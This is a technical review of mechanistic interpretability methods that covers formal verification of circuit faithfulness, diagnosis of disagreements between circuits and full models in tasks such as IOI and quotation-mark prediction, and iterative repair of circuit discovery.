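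The circuit and the full model need to receive the same input. With separate inputs, the verifier would compare the model on one image with the circuit on another, and could report a large difference even for a perfect circuit.

For patching robustness, one copy runs the full model on the patch input z. Extra connections carry the outputs of its non-circuit components into the other copy, which runs the circuit on the fixed clean image x. Because x is fixed, the program computes the full model's logit on x beforehand and treats it as a constant. With three copies, the researchers can vary the clean and patch inputs together. The verifier then computes an upper bound on the largest disagreement over both inputs, the same maximum that an adversarial search tries to find.

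### Results on image networks

The networks are small. They classify handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), or predict a number for guiding an aircraft along a taxiway (TaxiNet). The components are single neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in an image, in the others.

The researchers made at least 100 batches of three images per network and extracted one circuit for each batch. Their procedure starts from the full model and tries to remove one component at a time, from the last layers to the first, by setting it to zero. The sampling version removes a component if the gap stays within the tolerance on the three images. The certified version removes it only if the verifier proves that the gap stays within the tolerance throughout the region. The table gives averages for the input-robustness experiment.

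| Network | Components | Robust circuits, sampling | Robust circuits, certified | Circuit size, sampling | Circuit size, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 46.5% | 100% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 min |
| MNIST | 34 | 19.2% | 100% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 48 | 27.6% | 100% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 9.5% | 100% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 min |

(The paper also gives the number of MNIST components as 31, but its layer sizes add up to 34.)

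The sampling version took less than a third of a second per circuit. The certified circuits are 2% to 26% larger, so robustness required only a few extra components. The 100% figure follows from the procedure, which accepts a removal only if the verifier can certify it.

The low percentages for sampling exclude timeouts. Each query had a limit of 45 seconds for splitting the domain, and the researchers dropped any batch where the check of the sampled circuit timed out. This removed 1% of the batches for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, 1.6% for GTSRB and 5% for TaxiNet. Even if every dropped TaxiNet circuit had been robust, the share of robust circuits would rise only from 9.5% to 14%.

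However, the baseline was weak because it tested only the three original images, not random or optimized images from the region around them. The results show that agreement on three images is weak evidence of agreement on nearby images, but not that certification beats a circuit search that attacks the region at every step. Such a search would be much faster than certification and might find most of the same failures.

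The percentages also depend on the radius. For MNIST, 46% of the sampled circuits were robust at a radius of 0.005, 19.2% at 0.01 and none at 0.05. At the largest radius, the certified circuits contained 28.8 of the 34 neurons on average, so they explained little about which parts of the network matter.

The result also depends on how disagreement is measured. The main experiments limit only the difference in the correct class's logit, to 2 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and to 5 for GTSRB. A circuit can satisfy this limit and still predict a different class from the model. In a separate MNIST test, the researchers required the circuit to keep at least half of the model's original margin between the two leading classes. By this standard, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust, with an average of only 5.2 neurons. The share was 6% when no logit could differ by more than 4.

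### Varying the replacement values

For patching robustness, the researchers compared certified circuits with circuits found under zero ablation and mean ablation, with means taken over 100 training images. All the certified circuits were again robust.

| Network | Robust, zero ablation | Robust, mean ablation | Batches dropped for timeouts | Size: zero, mean, certified | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
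| CIFAR-10 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 31% | 65.1, 64.1, 65.6 | 90 min |
| MNIST | 58.0% | 55.7% | 12% | 20.0, 19.2, 17.0 | 12 min |
| GTSRB | 38.0% | 40.5% | 6.2% | 32.6, 33.4, 34.3 | 48 min |
| TaxiNet | 57.1% | 63.3% | 2% | 5.8, 5.4, 5.4 | 3 min |

Timeouts matter more here. The 46.4% for CIFAR-10 covers only the 69 batches on which the verifier reached a result. Across all 100 batches, the share of robust circuits could be anywhere from 32% to 63% under zero ablation and from 23% to 54% under mean ablation.

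The certified MNIST circuits are smaller than the others even though their test is stricter, probably because the replacement values come from images close to the original. These values preserve much of the information that zeros or averages destroy, so the circuit can leave out more components. If the region containing those images shrank to the original image alone, the replacement values would equal the model's own, and even an empty circuit would match the model perfectly. In the experiments, the certified circuits averaged 17.0 neurons at r = 0.01 and 11.3 at r = 0.005.

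Patching robustness with a small radius is therefore a much weaker claim than success under resample ablation in the IOI task, where the patch sentence replaces all the names. It shows only that small changes to the replacement values are harmless, so the circuit may still need help from the rest of the model to compute the answer.

Certifying both conditions together can also rule out cases where circuit discovery stops with more components than it needs. Suppose one component of a network computes x₂, two others each compute x₁, and the output is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is x₂. Removing any single component changes the output, so a search that removes one at a time keeps all three, even though the component that computes x₂ is enough by itself.

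*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that adding a component to a circuit that passes the combined test can't make it fail, provided that the region for patch inputs contains the region for clean inputs and one more condition holds. This is because the component's clean output was already among the replacement values that the verifier had checked.

The further condition is that activations taken from two different inputs always form a combination that some single input could also produce. This is a strong requirement because later components depend on earlier ones, and mixing two runs can easily create a state that no single input would produce.

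### Asking a solver for a counterexample

Somani compares circuits with a short program that states what the circuit is supposed to compute. The tool is a solver for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which takes a list of equations and logical conditions and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that no such values exist. The query is

Is there an x in D such that C(x) ≠ P(x)?

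Here D is the domain, C(x) is the token that the circuit chooses from a short list of candidates, and P(x) is the program's choice. If the solver finds an x in D where C(x) and P(x) differ, the program is wrong about the circuit. If the solver proves that no such x exists, the program describes the circuit's choices on the whole domain.

In one experiment, Somani took circuits for quotation marks and brackets from earlier work on transformers with few nonzero weights. Solvers can handle a small ReLU network more easily than the circuit itself, so Somani trained one to reproduce each circuit's choices. Somani then searched for a simple program that fit the available examples and used a solver to compare the program with the small network.

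The quotation-mark program was right on all the examples used to find it, but the solver found a three-token counterexample, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. The program closed the quotation with a double mark, while the circuit and the small network closed it with a single one. The program's answer looks correct, but it counts as an error because the program was meant to describe the circuit. For brackets, the solver proved that the program and the small network agree on every input in the domain.

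Somani's largest result concerns a model the size of GPT-2 small and 1,280 prompts that need a closing quotation mark. Somani changed the model in several steps to make a proof possible:

- Piecewise linear functions replaced the usual ones in the attention heads and MLPs.
- Further training allowed the removal of all 25 normalization steps.
- After attempts to extract an exact small circuit from the resulting model had failed, fixed rules based on the tokens and their positions replaced the learned choice of where to attend in two selected attention heads.
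- A last round of training adjusted only what the modified heads read and write.

The resulting circuit has three edges, which lead from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to one of the modified heads, and from that head to the output. Somani proved that this circuit makes the same choice as the reference program on all 1,280 prompts, and that each edge is necessary for 640 of them. The proofs took 67 seconds in total.

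Unlike enumeration, the proofs also cover continuous changes to the final residual stream. Without a normalization step, the logits are linear in this vector. If u and v are the weights that produce the logits of the chosen and the rejected quotation mark, and m is the difference between these logits, the choice is stable as long as no coordinate changes by as much as

m / Σ |uᵢ − vᵢ|.

The denominator is the fastest rate at which equal changes to all coordinates can reduce the margin. The smallest stable radius across the prompts was 0.015.

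The solver checked a circuit from a modified version of GPT-2 against a program. Somani also ran the full modified model, which chose the same quotation mark as the program on all 1,280 prompts, so the circuit agrees with that model on that choice. The proof doesn't cover the original GPT-2 or any other token the model might predict.

The modified model doesn't depend heavily on the circuit either. When Somani disabled both heads that had received fixed rules, including the one in the circuit, the model still chose correctly on 1,256 prompts, so other parts of the network could already perform the task.

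### Certified bounds for replacement networks

Ladner and Althoff also used a verifier to compute an upper bound on the largest coordinate difference between a replacement network's output and the vector it should reproduce. Their attacks give a lower bound on this difference over the same box, which is built from paraphrases of a sentence.

Their verifier represents a set of vectors by a center and a list of directions in which the vector can move. Linear steps transform this description exactly. At each nonlinear function, the verifier substitutes a linear approximation and adds an interval large enough to contain the error. It passes the same input box through the original layer and the replacement network, then subtracts one resulting description from the other. This preserves their shared dependence on the input, as the joint encoding does for circuits.

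The program searches for the smallest limit it can prove, usually starting at 100. It halves the limit after each proof and doubles it after each failure until it has one limit it proved and one it couldn't, then searches between them. A timeout counts as a failure, so timeouts can make the reported limit too high but never too low.

For a sparse autoencoder on the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the median bounds were:

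| Change to the sentence | Lower bound, from attacks | Upper bound, certified | Undecided features |
|---|---|---|---|
| One synonym | 0.055 | 0.225 | 5,336 |
| All synonyms | 0.097 | 0.727 | 100,559 |
| Rephrased | 0.187 | 1.935 | 131,037 |

The upper bound is about four times the lower one for a single synonym and ten times for full rephrasing. The autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest of its 131,072 features. The last column suggests that the gap widens because, as the box grows, the verifier can no longer determine which features these will be and has to allow for the worst possible selection.

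In deeper layers the bounds can become useless. The next table compares two versions of a GPT-2 autoencoder at layer 6, with the same permitted change in every coordinate. One is the original, and the other is a version that Ladner and Althoff retrained with a penalty on the size of the set of differences.

| Permitted change | Certified limit, original | Certified limit, retrained |
|---|---|---|
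| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

Retraining helped for all but the smallest changes. On the boxes built from paraphrases, it reduced the certified limit by about 90%. Even so, the verifier could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 strongest features.

In all five models that Ladner and Althoff tested, the gap widened in later layers. The differences found by attacks grew too, so an imprecise verifier can't be the whole explanation. Ladner and Althoff suggest that later layers perform more complex computations, which the replacement networks fail to capture.

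Another reason may be scale, since the bounds are absolute differences and the vectors themselves tend to grow with depth. In the GPT-2-sized model that Somani prepared, the standard deviation at the normalization steps rose from about 0.03 in early layers to 0.3 near the output. An error that stayed at 10% of this standard deviation would also grow tenfold. Dividing the bounds by the typical size of each layer's values would help separate these explanations.

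### What blocks the same proofs for language-model circuits

No published proof appears to limit the gap between a circuit and an unmodified language model over a domain too large to enumerate. One difficulty is attention, where a head compares a query with a key by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the products. Both vectors depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound products of two unknown numbers.

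When q and k each lie between −1 and 1, the planes q − k + 1 and k − q + 1 lie on or above the product qk.

| q | k | Product | First plane | Second plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each plane is exact in some places and far too high in others. Taking the lower plane at every point would be tighter, but the result would not be linear, and the number of cases would multiply with every product. In GPT-2 small, a single attention score is the sum of 64 products, so the errors add up quickly.

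Liu and colleagues express the lower of the two planes with a ReLU, which lets them reuse methods for bounding ordinary ReLU networks. This made the bounds tighter on most of their 1,400 test problems. They tested small text classifiers, the largest of which was TinyBERT, a compressed language model.

The next step in attention, softmax, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then multiplies these weights by the values it copies, which creates further products of unknown numbers. According to *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026), existing verifiers bound softmax without considering how the network will use the weights, which makes the limits looser than necessary. The paper proves that if each score can vary only within its own interval, the worst case always has every score at one end of its interval, and that it is enough to check a number of candidates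 proportional to the input's length.

This gives the best possible limit when each score can vary independently within its interval, but the scores in a real head depend on one another. Changing one word can raise some scores, lower others, and change the copied values. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested their method on small image networks with attention.

Normalization causes a different problem. Before most components read the residual stream, a language model divides it by its standard deviation, which also depends on the input, so the verifier has to handle a square root and a division by an unknown number. Somani first tried a piecewise-linear substitute in a model with about 8,000 parameters. In one version of that model, the verifier returned "unknown" for half of the 128 inputs of each task, even for changes as small as 0.001. It could not show that the vector stayed within one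 linear piece, although nobody found a change that altered the model's choice. Without any normalization, the same kind of model passed at every radius tested.

The inputs are also hard to describe to a verifier. A verifier works most easily with a continuous region, but a box around the vectors for all possible names in an IOI sentence would consist mostly of points that match no token. The proof has to cover those points too, so it might fail even if the limit holds for every real name. Checking one combination of names at a time avoids this problem but amounts to enumeration.

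Resample ablation makes the task even larger because the joint network needs three copies of the model: one for the clean input, one for the patch input and one for the circuit. For GPT-2 small, the joint network would have 36 attention layers. The transformers in the 2026 competition had two or three layers with three heads each. Their designers had also replaced the usual normalization with a simpler kind, and each pixel in the test images could change by at most 1/255.

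Ladner and Althoff propose verifying one layer at a time. For each layer, the verifier would take a box of possible inputs and compute a box that contains all the outputs. If each output box fits inside the next layer's input box, the separate proofs combine into one for the whole model. Their current input boxes are too small for this. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the box would have to be about five times as large, and a larger box loosens the certified limits.

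## Finding out why a circuit and its model disagree on an input

A large gap shows that a circuit and its full model disagree on an input, but not why. For example, on the sentence in which Jacob gives Stephen a necklace, the model predicts "Stephen" and the IOI circuit predicts "Jacob". The circuit might lack a component that the model uses here, or values from the patch sentence might have shifted its prediction toward "Jacob". The ablation might have disturbed components that work normally in the intact model. Or the model might reach "Stephen" by a backup route outside the circuit.

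The table gives a test for each cause, in an order that a researcher could follow.

| Possible cause | Test | Sign that the cause applies |
|---|---|---|
| Leak from the patch input | Keep the clean input and change the patch input | The gap is large only with certain patch inputs |
| Effect of the ablation | Change the replacement values without adding information about the clean input | The gap closes |
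| Missing component | Put the clean values back on excluded edges, one edge at a time | A few edges close the gap |
| Backup route | Disable the circuit inside the full model | The model still gives the same answer |

The causes can overlap. A leak has to travel along an edge outside the circuit, so finding a leak also shows that this edge affects the output.

### Confirming the gap

The researcher should first rerun the pair and check that the gap is consistent with the logits, since several of the published mixed pairs fail this check. If the search used a ratio, the researcher should also look at the raw difference. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) extracted a separate circuit for each sentence in a subject–verb agreement task and divided each circuit's error by the size of the model's effect. Most sentences from one template had low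 ratios, but one reached 20. The high ratios came mostly from sentences where the model's effect was close to zero. The raw error tended to be larger where the effect was larger, so the sentences with the highest ratios were not the ones with the largest raw errors.

KL divergence can also fail because of rounding, which in Pythia-160M gave some tokens a probability of exactly zero and made the divergence infinite. Computing the log probabilities directly from the logits avoids this.

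### Leaks from the patch input

When the clean and patch sentences share a name, it is hard to tell which sentence the circuit copied it from. Four of the ten worst matched IOI pairs that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso list share a name in this way.

| Gap | Receiver and giver in the clean sentence | Names in the patch sentence, in order | Circuit's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.07 | Stephen, Jacob | Jacob, Kelly, Adam | Jacob |
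| 6.37 | Brandon, Rachel | Rachel, Jesse, Paul | Rachel |
| 6.19 | Stephanie, Joseph | Joseph, Nathan, Jennifer | Joseph |
| 5.86 | Patrick, Rachel | Samuel, Lauren, Patrick | Rachel |

With 87 names to choose from, a random patch sentence shares a name with the clean sentence only about 7% of the time, and only about one in 300 random lists of ten would contain four or more such collisions. A shared name therefore seems to make a large gap more likely.

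The position of the giver's name in the patch sentence may matter too. In the first three rows, it comes first, where the clean sentence has the receiver's name. Resample ablation copies values position by position, so an excluded edge that would normally carry "Stephen" carries "Jacob" instead. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from the giver mainly by marking a position, and less by marking the name. The circuit could therefore correctly avoid Jacob's position and still pick up "Jacob" from Stephen's. By chance, the giver's name would come first in three or more of ten patch sentences in only about one in 6,000 lists. But the pattern was found in this same list, so it needs to be tested on a fresh sample.

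In the other six pairs, the sentences share no name, yet the gaps still range from 5.60 to 6.62. Only one of the four pairs with Rachel as the giver has a patch sentence that mentions her. In the last row of the table, the shared name is the right answer, so copying it would have helped.

A rerun with the same clean input and many patch inputs would test for a leak directly:

1. Keep the sentence about Stephen and Jacob, and run the circuit with 1,000 random patch sentences that mention the same house and necklace.
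2. Add 100 patch sentences with "Jacob" in each of the three name positions, because only about 3% of the random ones will contain his name.
3. Compare the gaps without "Jacob" to the gaps for each position.
4. Return to the original patch sentence and change only "Jacob" to another name.

If the gap drops whenever "Jacob" is absent, to about 0.4 (the median for matched pairs), the patch sentence was responsible. If it stays near 7, the clean sentence causes the failure regardless of the patch sentence. A partial drop would suggest that both sentences contribute. Testing all ten pairs this way takes about 26,000 forward passes, or less than half a minute at 1,000 passes per second.

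The docstring failures involving "file" need the reverse design, which keeps the patch input, replaces "file" with another word, and varies the clean input.

### Effects of the ablation

An ablation can make a circuit look better as well as worse, because it may remove information that would have pushed the circuit toward a wrong answer. One warning sign of this is that the circuit does the task better than the model it came from.

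This happened on the prompts in which Nainani and colleagues repeated the receiver's name. They tested the version in which Mary was happy and one in which she also sat on a bench. They ran 200 prompts of each type under mean ablation and divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's.

| Prompts | Model | Circuit | Faithfulness (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
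| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The extra mentions make the task harder for the model but hardly affect the circuit, because ablation removes the information about them. In the original circuit, only the giver's second mention has a path to the end of the prompt through the duplicate token and induction heads. Paths from other words had little effect on the original prompts, so they were left out of the circuit and are mean-ablated. When "Mary" also occurs twice, these heads get no information about that repetition. They detect only that "John" has occurred before, so the circuit always suppresses "John" and chooses "Mary".

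Attention patterns support this account. In the full model, one S-inhibition head attends about equally to the second mentions of the two names. In the circuit, the same head attends more than twice as much to the second mention of John as to the second mention of Mary. One duplicate token head and two induction heads show a similar shift. Two other S-inhibition heads attend much more to the second mention of John even in the full model, which may be why the model still usually answers correctly. Nainani and colleagues call the effect S2 hacking, where S2 is the second mention of the subject (the giver).

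The quickest check for an ablation effect is to rerun the clean input under resample, mean and zero ablation. If the gap disappears under one of them, the gap depends on the replacement values. A gap that persists under all three could still be an ablation effect. With the repeated "Mary", for example, every kind of ablation would block the same paths.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether ablation also misleads researchers choosing between circuits. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size for the same task. They counted a circuit as better if it gave the model's answer more often on 100 test prompts under resample ablation (for greater-than, if it gave a valid year more often). They then checked whether the better circuit also had the better faithfulness score, measured by average KL divergence on 100 other prompts.

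Four automatic methods found circuits for the IOI, greater-than, docstring and acronym tasks. Under resample ablation, the worse circuit scored better in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Under zero ablation, it scored better in 37.6% to 44.1% of pairs.

The resample figures are weaker evidence than they seem. In the misranked pairs, the worse circuit trailed by only 0.9 to 2 percentage points on average. Each circuit ran with three patch inputs per prompt, so one point is three answers out of 300. Both rankings also used the same kind of ablation. Some reversals may therefore come from chance, or from the difference between measuring a whole distribution and counting answers.

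The results for zero ablation are harder to dismiss. In a separate experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced parts of the known greater-than circuit with randomly chosen edges. Zero ablation gave the worse circuit the better score in 53% of pairs, and in those pairs the two circuits differed by an average of 26 points.

They also tested whether the replacement values caused the reversals. For each of 100 misranked pairs of circuits, they tried restoring the intact model's values on up to 50 random sets of edges outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, at least one set corrected the ranking on both groups of prompts. For 60 pairs, a set of the smallest size they tried was enough, typically 17 edges leading into a single component.

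Fifty attempts give a close ranking many chances to flip, so it would help to know how often the same procedure turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the restored values may also supply information the circuit would not compute by itself.

If restoring an edge closes the gap between the circuit and the model on an input, the edge might carry information that the circuit lacks, or it might only provide the conditions under which the circuit normally works. To help tell these apart, the researcher could rerun the circuit with that edge set to its value from a similar prompt that has different names. If the gap still closes, the circuit did not need the edge to supply the names in the clean input. If only the clean value closes the gap, the edge probably carries information that the model uses on this input.

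### Missing components

To look for a missing component, a researcher can restore the excluded edges one at a time:

1. Run the full model on the clean input and store every component's output.
2. Run the circuit on the same pair, but let one excluded edge carry its stored clean value. Record how much the gap shrinks.
3. Repeat this for every excluded edge.
4. Add the edge that helped most to the circuit, and start again with the larger circuit until the gap is within the tolerance.

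The IOI circuit leaves out about 32,000 edges, so restoring them one at a time takes around half a minute at 1,000 runs per second. Restoring together all the excluded edges that feed the same input takes 445 runs (three inputs for each of the 144 heads, one for each of the 12 MLPs, and one for the final output). Restoring edges together can also reveal those that help only in combination.

An edge restored in the second step carries its value from the intact model, while an edge added in the fourth carries whatever its source computes during the ablated run. Suppose the model uses the path from head A through head B to the output, and the circuit contains neither edge. Restoring the edge from B to the output removes the disagreement, because the stored value already includes A's contribution. Adding that edge to the circuit may do nothing, because B still receives patched values from A.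 When restoring an edge works and adding it doesn't, the researcher should look at the inputs to that edge's source.

Restoring every excluded edge always closes the gap between the circuit's output and the full model's, since the circuit then reproduces the full model. Closing the gap is informative only if a small set of edges does it and random sets of the same size do not.

Nainani and colleagues used a version of this method on the prompts that mention "Mary" twice. They restored the paths from one word at a time into the duplicate token heads and the previous token heads that support them. Restoring the paths from the second "Mary" brought the circuit closest to the model and required ten edges, two for each of five heads. Paths from the first "Mary" made little difference, and those from other words made the match worse.

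The repair was only partial. It lowered the circuit's average logit difference from 2.72 to 1.62, while the model's is 2.12, so the circuit went from 0.60 above the model to 0.50 below it. On the prompts with three mentions, adding 20 edges worked better and moved the circuit's average from 1.95 above the model's to 0.25 below it. The original circuit is 0.37 below the model on the original prompts, so other missing parts may account for some of the remaining gap. These figures are averages, so a researcher diagnosing one input would have to check that the added edges close the gap on that input.

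The case also shows why the categories overlap. The ablation hid Mary's second mention only because the circuit lacks edges that the model uses when both names repeat. Those edges hardly matter on the original prompts.

Sometimes adding a few edges to a circuit won't fix a disagreement because the model handles the input with a largely different circuit. Repairing the failure edge by edge would then amount to adding a second circuit. Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit from each of two sentences in the subject–verb agreement task, and the two circuits shared only 13% of their edges. For the prompt "The teachers the parent", the model gave the right verb form 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong one. The circuit from that prompt kept the right form 7 points ahead, but the circuit from the other sentence put the wrong form 22 points ahead.

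### Backup routes

Disabling a circuit inside the full model shows what the rest of the model can do without it, which running the circuit alone doesn't show. Somani ran this test on the quotation-mark circuit. Without the two selected heads, the model still answered 1,256 of 1,280 prompts correctly, and this was already true before those heads received fixed rules. Disabling the whole selected circuit left only 710 correct, not far above the 640 expected from guessing. The model therefore has a backup route that avoids those two heads but seems to need other parts of the circuit.

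The test also helped explain individual errors. After Somani installed the fixed rules, but before any further training, the full model made 23 mistakes, all among the 24 prompts that the backup route could not handle. On the other prompts, the backup route may have masked errors in the modified heads. Running the circuit alone would remove the backup route, and any errors it had masked would appear as gaps between the circuit and the full model.

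A lesion can also create a route that seems to have been there already. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads at once, the average logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads took over, including some that had behaved quite differently before. A route that starts working only after the lesion can't explain why the intact model disagreed with the circuit.

The researcher should therefore check whether the suspected route was active to begin with, by patching it in the full model and leaving the circuit alone. If the model becomes less confident in its answer, the route was contributing on that input. On the sentence about Stephen and Jacob, the same patch would also test the suggestion that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when a sentence mentions a romantic object.

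Backup routes don't always make a circuit and its model disagree. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Each circuit matches the model on every input, so no search over inputs would reveal the other, but disabling one of them in the full model would.

### What a single disagreement proves

Wu and colleagues argue that one input is weak evidence of whether a circuit and a model use the same algorithm, since two very different functions can have the same value at one point. In their experiments, a circuit with 31 edges missed the model's effect on one sentence by only 27%. Some larger circuits for the same sentence missed it by around 80 times the effect, although adding edges should generally bring a circuit closer to the model. Dividing by the model's small effect exaggerates the difference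 between these circuits, but the 31-edge circuit's good score was still probably a coincidence.

This is a strong objection to trusting agreement on one input, but a much weaker one to trusting a disagreement. Two systems that carry out the same algorithm must give the same output on every input, as Wu and colleagues accept. A claim that a circuit stays within some tolerance of the model on every input in a domain is therefore false if the two differ by more than that tolerance on even one of those inputs.

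Somani defines a circuit as faithful only if it makes the same choice as the model on every input in the domain. Somani also required circuits to be right on every new prompt they were tested on, and rejected a 17-edge quotation-mark circuit that was right on 511 of 512.

One input where a circuit and its model disagree still doesn't show that the circuit is wrong about most of the domain, or that another circuit with a smaller worst gap is closer to the model's algorithm. Adding the right edges to a circuit can improve its overall match to the model while making the match worse on a particular input.

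One input also doesn't refute a claim about an average, such as the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for the IOI circuit. The failure on Stephen and Jacob contradicts the stronger claim that these edges are enough to pick out the name that occurs only once, whatever the names are. The full model predicts "Stephen", which matches the three-step description, so the failure counts against the choice of edges or the ablation, but not against the description of the model's answers.

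## Using divergent inputs to find better circuits

When a counterexample shows that a circuit lacks edges the model needs, a researcher can use it to find a better circuit. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggested either inspecting the failures and fixing them by hand or building worst-case measures into an automatic method for finding circuits. They expected the automatic method to produce circuits that are more robust, and perhaps closer to the model on average, but did not test it in that paper.

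### The repair loop

1. Extract a circuit from a set of discovery prompts.
2. Search the domain for inputs on which the gap exceeds the tolerance.
3. Set aside gaps that come from the patch input or the ablation rather than from missing edges.
4. Add the remaining failures to the discovery prompts, or score candidate circuits by their worst gap, and extract again.
5. Search again, using only inputs that played no part in the earlier rounds. If the circuit fails, these inputs join the discovery prompts and the loop repeats.

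The fourth step matters because automatic methods usually average over the discovery prompts. ACDC, which Conmy and colleagues introduced, removes an edge if doing so raises the average KL divergence by less than a threshold. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran it on Pythia-160M with a threshold of 0.00063 and 1,050 prompts. Suppose an edge matters for only one of those prompts, and removing it raises the KL divergence there by 0.6. The average rises by only 0.00057, so ACDC removes the edge. If ten such edges matter only for the same prompt, ACDC could remove them one after another. The KL divergence on that prompt might reach 6, while the average would rise by less than 0.006.

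Giving the failing prompt the weight of 20 ordinary ones would raise each edge's effect on the average to about 0.011, and ACDC would keep all ten. Alternatively, the program could remove an edge only if the largest gap on the discovery prompts stays within the tolerance. A single odd prompt could then block many removals, so a high percentile, or the average of the largest 1% of gaps, may work better. None of these scores reflects failures on prompts outside the discovery set, so the loop also needs a search for such prompts.

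The fifth step doesn't need fresh inputs if the discovery prompts cover the whole domain, as they could for the 81,480 matched greater-than pairs.

### Somani's three rounds

Somani ran a version of this loop in 2026 on a model the size of GPT-2 small, looking for circuits that choose the right closing quotation mark or bracket. Each new test set came from a generator that did not use the model's outputs, so the tests were not adversarial. But Somani required a perfect score and used every failure in the next round.

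The pilot had used the flawed dataset of 16 prompts, each repeated eight times, with no separate test set. Both circuits got every prompt right, but Somani rejected this as evidence of generalization. In later rounds, Somani treated a test set as development data once anyone had seen results on it, and never used it as a test again.

| Round | Prompts used to select the circuit | New test prompts | Quotation-mark circuit, correct | Bracket circuit, correct |
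|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| Second | 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| Third | 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

Between the second and third rounds, Somani set a new rule for choosing among candidate circuits. It ranked them first by their smallest margin between two candidate tokens on any development prompt, and then by their number of edges. Ranking by the smallest margin is a worst-case approach like the one uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had proposed, although theirs used KL divergence. The resulting bracket circuit was right on all 512 new prompts, but it had 340 edges and used all 144 attention heads. The quotation-mark circuit had only 17 edges and missed one prompt, which needed a double quotation mark.

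The scores probably measure agreement with a reference program that returns the correct closing token, rather than with the full model. Somani defines exactness as making the same choice as that program, but doesn't state what the circuits were compared with in these rounds. The two comparisons would give the same scores if the full model was right on every prompt, but if it made mistakes, a circuit could get a perfect score by disagreeing with it on those prompts. Somani accepts that a circuit selected by comparison with the program may not be the mechanism the model uses.

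The perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they look. A circuit that fails on one prompt in 512 has a 61% chance of passing a test of 256 prompts, so the quotation-mark circuits may have been no better in the first two rounds than in the third. Even the bracket circuit's 512 correct answers show only that its error rate on such prompts is below 0.6%, with 95% confidence.

It is hard to tell what improved the bracket circuit. The number of development prompts grew in every round, the selection rule changed before the last round, and Somani gives the circuit's size only for that round. More data, a better rule and a larger circuit could each have helped.

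### When a larger circuit stops being an explanation

The final bracket circuit contains 158 nodes. A model of this size has 144 heads and 12 MLPs, which with the input and output also make 158, so the circuit seems to include every node in the graph. Somani describes such a circuit as effectively unpruned. (The 340 edges must come from a much coarser graph than the one in which GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges.) The circuit passes the test, but researchers can no longer use it to identify which heads matter for brackets.

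Both tasks require finding the opening symbol and choosing the closing symbol of the same type. Somani concludes that the difference in circuit size reflects how the model distributes the two behaviors, not how hard they are. That is plausible, but the selection rule may also have contributed. It ranked the margin above the number of edges, so it could select a large circuit even if a smaller one was also right on every prompt. The result therefore doesn't prove that the bracket task needs all 144 heads.

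What each repair adds is a more useful sign of whether a circuit is still an explanation than its number of edges, which has no particular cutoff. If a few edges fix a group of failures, and a researcher can say what information those edges carry, the larger circuit explains more than the smaller one did. The loop is gradually rebuilding the full model if every new batch of failures requires another scattered set of edges. Plotting the worst gap between circuit and model on fresh inputs against the number of edges would help tell these cases apart.

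When repairs become impractical, the researcher can keep the small circuit and make a weaker claim about it. For many purposes, a 17-edge circuit with one known failure in 512 prompts is more informative than a 340-edge circuit with none. The researcher can also narrow the domain or give separate circuits for different groups of inputs. Somani stopped extracting circuits after the third round and built the modified model with the three-edge quotation-mark circuit, whose proof covers only the 1,280 prompts of that round.

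### Does a different circuit mean a different mechanism?

Extracting the circuit again after adding counterexamples will usually return different edges. Extraction is noisy enough to produce different edges anyway, so the change alone doesn't show that the model handles the new inputs by a different mechanism.

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this noise in their copying task, in which a sequence of five tokens appears twice and the model has to predict the token that followed the sequence the first time. They extracted circuits for four bands of token frequency, from rare to common, and for a control set that mixed the bands. They drew three independent sets of prompts for each of the five conditions. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined edges on average, and two circuits from different bands shared 36.6%, so most of the variation was unrelated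 to token frequency.

To test what the differing edges do, they started with a circuit made of the edges common to all five conditions, which answers only about 12% of prompts correctly in Pythia-1.4B. They then added the edges found for just one condition. This raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that condition and 73 on the others. Adding the same number of random edges instead raised it by one point.

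To check that the test could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task with two known mechanisms. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or answer from a memorized table. In six models, direct ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and table lookup depended on MLPs. Circuits for the same cue shared 79% of their edges, while circuits for different cues shared 21%. Edges specific to one cue gave no benefit on prompts with the other cue.

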